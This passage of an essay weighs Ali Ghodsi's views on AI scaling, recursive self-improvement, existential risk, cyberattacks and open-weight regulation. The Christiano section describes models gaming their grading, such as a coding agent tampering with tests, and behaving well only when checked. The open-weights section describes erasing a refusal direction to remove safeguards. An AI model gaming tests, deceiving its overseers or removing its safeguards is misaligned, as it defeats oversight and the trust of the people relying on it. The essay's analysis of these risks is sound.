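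Yet his own company's figures show rapid adoption in places. He said in December 2025 that AI agents were launching more than 80% of the new databases on Databricks, and by June customers were running so many agents that the bills had become their main worry. He reconciles the two with management scholar Ethan Mollick's phrase "jagged frontier", which means that AI is very good at some kinds of work, such as software engineering, and poor at others that look no harder. Context can't be the whole explanation, because a large company's code is also full of undocumented history. Models probably do better at software partly because developers have trained them intensively on code and because a computer can check much of the result.

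### Did larger models stop paying off?

In his June interview with Bloomberg, Ghodsi complained that everyone was focused on superintelligence and on whether they could "continue the scaling laws". Scaling laws are measured relationships between a model's performance and the computing power, data and parameters used to train it. In 2025 he had argued that giant pretrained models were bringing smaller gains than before. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers, to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions.

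Outsiders could not check his claim properly until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability *p* that it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for each of the *N* tokens in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average them:

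loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

The losses below are OpenAI's, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists them, and lower is better. The last column converts each loss into the average probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
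| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

The data support Ghodsi for 2025, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that on this measure GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. The main exception was the larger GPT-4.5. Progress then sped up sharply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the data and finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months.

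The acceleration may have a more mundane explanation than a new way of getting gains from pretraining. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the acceleration may be a one-off. But this explanation would also weaken Ghodsi's argument, because it would mean the earlier slowdown came from one company's engineering trouble, not from a limit on what larger models can do.

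The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can shift the scores. Kaplan (2026) emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, which also shows loss falling over time.

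That omission matters for 2025, because AI kept improving while OpenAI's pretraining did not advance. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated on three of its four measures around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The exception was a test that let models submit code only five times and use no outside tools. So even when Ghodsi was right about pretraining, AI was not necessarily running out of room to improve.

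It has not slowed since, either. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). However, the index has not shown the same sharp break as OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers hypothesised in a note of 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

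### Who needs a smarter model?

Ghodsi's claim that "we don't need AI to get smarter" fits his customers much better than it fits everyone else. An insurer whose claims records sit in six incompatible systems will probably gain more from sorting them out than from the next frontier model. But a mathematician working on an open problem doesn't need a map of a company's documents, and OpenAI says the groundbreaking results came when its models got better. Kan and colleagues designed their benchmark around fields where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, biology and materials science. In those fields, a better model could produce a discovery that no amount of company data would have supplied. The laboratories pursuing superintelligence also want AI that can improve AI, and a more intelligent model is a large part of that goal.

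## How dangerous does he think AI is, and what should governments do?

In November 2023 Ghodsi appeared at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit with Naveen Rao, a co-founder of MosaicML, which Databricks had bought that summer. The journalist Eric Newcomer asked them about existential risk and mentioned that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had put the chance of something really bad happening at about 20%. Both men thought this was far too high, and one called the number "completely random", but they differed somewhat on how great the risk was.

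### The cost of reproduction

In Newcomer's *Databricks CEO Ali Ghodsi & MosaicML Founder Naveen Rao Speak* (2023), the main reason Ghodsi and Rao gave for calm was that training is expensive and slow. GPT-4 took a great deal of money and time to train, and the scaling laws imply that a better model takes even more, so a model cannot quickly and cheaply produce improved versions of itself. If training a GPT-4 cost one cent and took one second, a program could run in a loop, making many slightly different models, testing them and starting the next round from the best. This method, called a genetic algorithm, could run without any people.

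Newcomer's summary credits the point about cost to Rao, and the transcript has no speaker labels. But Ghodsi had made the same argument in a conversation with Horowitz that September. He said he would worry if a model as good as the best could be trained in ten minutes. Someone would then tell a program to write new versions of itself, try a million of them in parallel and see whether they got smarter. A year later, a more efficient design might cut the training time to two minutes, which would speed up the loop.

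In that conversation he rejected two reassuring arguments. Marc Andreessen, Horowitz's co-founder at a16z, had compared AI to a toaster, which will not decide to kill its owner. Horowitz said that no language model had ever decided to do anything. Ghodsi replied that these systems can reason, and that one connected to robots and left to operate freely could do a lot of damage. He called a highly intelligent system with control over things "a big risk", but in 2023 he was reassured because he did not expect one soon.

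The one-cent test would allow plenty of time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Even if that cost fell tenfold every year, it would take ten years to reach one cent.

However, the test assumes that AI would improve itself by blind trial and error, which needs an enormous number of attempts. Human researchers instead choose a few promising ideas, try them on small models and train the large model once. An AI that could do their job could improve its successor at the prices laboratories already pay, so it would not need cheap training runs. Ghodsi told Horowitz of automating the loop that "nobody's really doing that". By August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and others were racing to automate AI research, according to *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026).

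### "Close to zero"

Ghodsi returned to the subject in September 2026 in a conversation with Martin Casado and Sarah Wang, partners at a16z, which has invested in Databricks. a16z published it as *Databricks CEO on AI Pacing, Cyber Risk, and the Enterprise*. He put the existential risk at "close to zero", according to the CEOInterviews.AI profile *Ali Ghodsi*. He said recursive self-improvement is slowed by its need for power, chips and engineers, and by failed training runs, which he knows firsthand from Databricks' work on DBRX.

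He also said that leaders have a responsibility "to not freak people out unnecessarily" unless they have a really good reason. His own tone has changed. In 2023, he answered "It is terrifying" when Newcomer asked whether it was terrifying, as a chief executive, that nobody understood exactly why the models worked.

The process that these brakes are supposed to slow is an old idea. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces it to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far cleverer than any person could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". Whether it would do so depends on how long each generation takes compared with the one before. Suppose the first improved model takes 12 months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor. If *r* is less than 1, the total time for any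 number of generations stays below

12 + 12*r* + 12*r*² + … = 12 / (1 − *r*) months

With *r* at 0.7, that limit is 40 months. Physical constraints would eventually end the process, but a lot could happen first. With *r* at 1, a new generation arrives every year and there is no explosion. AI that does more of the research lowers *r*, while shortages of power and chips and the growing difficulty of the problems raise it. To prevent an explosion, Ghodsi's brakes have to keep *r* close to 1 or above it.

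### Are the brakes working?

OpenAI's agents have begun to do some of the engineers' work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that in October they completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They did best at monitoring training runs, where they succeeded 79% of the time. This helps with the problem of failed runs, because an agent that notices a fault at night saves computing time that the laboratory would otherwise waste until morning. The agents succeeded only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users.

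This help is expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Agents can relieve a shortage of engineers, which is one of the limits Ghodsi sees on AI, but they tighten another by increasing the demand for chips.

In his December article on measuring capabilities, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have driven recent gains in capability more than additional computing power has. This weakens Ghodsi's argument, because people can still think of better algorithms when chips are scarce. But Kaplan also gave evidence for the argument. He called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work. James (2026), in *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, similarly concluded from a statement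 Anthropic made in June that faster development will need more compute before any company risks losing control.

METR made the most direct measurement of the overall effect when it assessed Anthropic's research in November. Salvaggio reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the work, "with substantial uncertainty". If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

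That is a large effect, though Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before it was due to sell shares to the public, and withheld from the published version the evidence that METR found most useful. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) mentions both problems but still concludes that a crude form of recursive self-improvement has begun. Part of the evidence is how laboratories now train models for office work. They buy thousands of simulated workplaces, each with documents, a task and rules for judging success, and have the model practise in them. Human experts design these workplaces, and AI agents are starting to speed up each step, including the interviews with the experts. People are still involved, which supports Ghodsi, but each can now produce more.

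One acceleration does not show that the next will be larger, and nobody has yet measured *r* over several generations. The four brakes may well prevent an explosion, but AI is already loosening two of them, and a slower process would still lead to the same kind of system a few years later. The evidence gives Ghodsi reason to doubt the shortest timelines, but it does not support "close to zero".

### Christiano's warning

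Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia (2026) reported the remark in *'Sock puppets'*. His reasoning starts with training, which rewards a model for scoring well. That is not quite the same as helping people, and models are learning to game the grading. For example, a programming agent rewarded for writing code that passes a test can earn full marks by tampering with the test. A more capable model would have more ways to do this, and might also learn to behave well only when someone is checking.

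Ghodsi's brakes do not address this because they limit how fast AI can improve, while Christiano is worried about what a sufficiently capable AI would do. A chip shortage, for example, could delay a dangerous model without making it honest. To answer Christiano, Ghodsi would need evidence that developers can control the models they build, or that capable models will remain out of reach for much longer than three years. Christiano's forecast is very uncertain because it depends on more than the fact that models cheat. He has to show that cheating on tasks will turn into an attempt to take control, that the attempt could succeed, and that both could happen by 2029.

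In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, puts the burden of proof on people who are unworried. He points out that they have no method for demonstrably controlling even current advanced systems, and asks whether humanity can take the chance while it is unsure. This is a reasonable demand, because the stakes are so high that the exact size of a small probability matters. Ghodsi has not said what probability he means by "close to zero". One in a thousand would mean about 8 million expected deaths from extinction, while one in a billion would mean 8. In 2023, either Ghodsi or a colleague on stage with him dismissed Amodei's 20% as random, but Ghodsi's own figure has no more calculation behind it.

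His advice to leaders has the same problem. Everyone agrees that leaders should not frighten people without good reason, but there is disagreement about whether they have one. The warnings also don't all come from companies selling AI. Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes a physics professor who calls full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

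### Cyberattacks

Hacking is the danger that Ghodsi does take seriously. *Ali Ghodsi* summarises his point that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its use in an attack has shrunk from years to hours. This matters because organisations are slow to install fixes. Suppose a hospital takes two weeks to update its systems after a software company announces a flaw. The hospital is safe if attackers need a year to work out how to exploit the flaw, but if they need only six hours, it is exposed for almost the whole two weeks.

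He also has a commercial reason to emphasise cyber risk over extinction, because Databricks sells a product to defend against hackers and has none that addresses extinction. In June, in *Databricks CEO on Unifying Data & AI Agents*, he called cyber "a big risk" while describing Lakewatch, the company's new security product.

Independent evidence supports him on this subject, however. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly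 all of those it had seen.

Ghodsi's view that cyberattacks are the real danger from AI is in tension with his opposition to banning the models that some of the attackers use.

### Why he opposes a ban

At the 2023 summit he called the idea of banning open language models "horrible" and "horrendous", and said it would stop all innovation. His main argument was about safety. He said nobody fully understands why the models work, and asked whether it was better for two companies to keep two secret models or for researchers around the world to study how to understand, control and align them. Rao added that a ban would help cause the harm it was meant to prevent, because fewer people would be working on the problem.

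Open weights do make some of this research possible, because outsiders can't examine or change the internal activity of a closed model. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, comparing each model's internal activity when it read harmful requests with its activity when it read harmless ones. In each model they found one pattern of activity that controlled whether it refused. When they erased the pattern, the model stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones.

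The strongest objection to openness is that the same discovery gives anyone with the weights a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards. If the developer of a closed model learns that criminals are using it, it can close their accounts or change the model for everyone. A developer that releases weights can do neither to copies people have already downloaded, so a mistaken release is permanent. Openness gives researchers more to work with, but they have to find and spread a defence before someone else exploits the weakness.

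A ban would not remove the danger, however. The British agency found attackers using resold access as well as open models, and in 2023 Ghodsi told Horowitz that bans are hard to enforce because weights leak. Today's leading open models are also mostly Chinese, so an American ban on releasing weights would leave them online. Short of a ban, governments could require developers to test whether a model would help hackers before releasing its weights, and delay only the dangerous ones. Open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by four to seven months. This already gives defenders some time to use the better models to find flaws before attackers do, though it only helps organisations that install the repairs.

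### Who should write the rules?

In the 2023 conversation, a speaker who is probably Ghodsi also complained that large developers tell governments their work is very dangerous and ask for regulation. The speaker said that regulators believe them, the press reports the danger and the public is frightened, and did not want to trust two or four companies to work the problem out. The economic point behind this is sound, because a rule that costs $10 million a year to comply with would hardly affect OpenAI but would force a university laboratory to stop. But a rule that benefits a company may still be necessary, just as openness can benefit Databricks and also be good for everyone else.

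Answering a question about regulation, the same speaker raised the worry that other countries might take American open models and use them. He thought it better for them to build on American technology than to develop their own. American start-ups now build on Chinese weights, so they depend on China in the way he wanted other countries to depend on the United States. This strengthens the case for American open models, but a government that accepted that case would have to find someone to pay for them.

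The two men were discussing President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It did not ban open weights, but asked the Commerce Department to consult on them. The first man to answer hoped that later laws would not ban open weights either. The second, who was probably Rao judging by the order of the answers, praised the choice of NIST, the federal standards agency, to do much of the work, but criticised the compute threshold.

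He objected that operations are not all alike. Chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers, and 10^26 low-precision calculations take less hardware than 10^26 high-precision ones. He also objected that AI changes so quickly that a fixed limit soon goes out of date. He thought this limit was high enough for the next year or two but would probably look silly in five.

A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed for training at six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. For DBRX, which came out five months later, that gives

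6 × (36 × 10^9) × (12 × 10^12) ≈ 2.6 × 10^24

This is about a fortieth of the threshold, so the order would not have applied to Databricks' largest model. The critic was right that the limit would become outdated, but he seems to have expected ordinary models to exceed it. Kaplan wrote that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026 instead took fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule meant for the most powerful models would not have covered those. Regulators could test what a model can do instead, but only once it exists, whereas a developer knows how much compute it plans to use before training starts.

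President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's legislature had used the same figure in SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities launched by IBM and Meta, objected that the bill would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people more reliant on proprietary ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The alliance's objections resemble Ghodsi's, but they are not evidence of Databricks' position on SB 1047 or on the frontier AI bills that members of Congress proposed in 2026.
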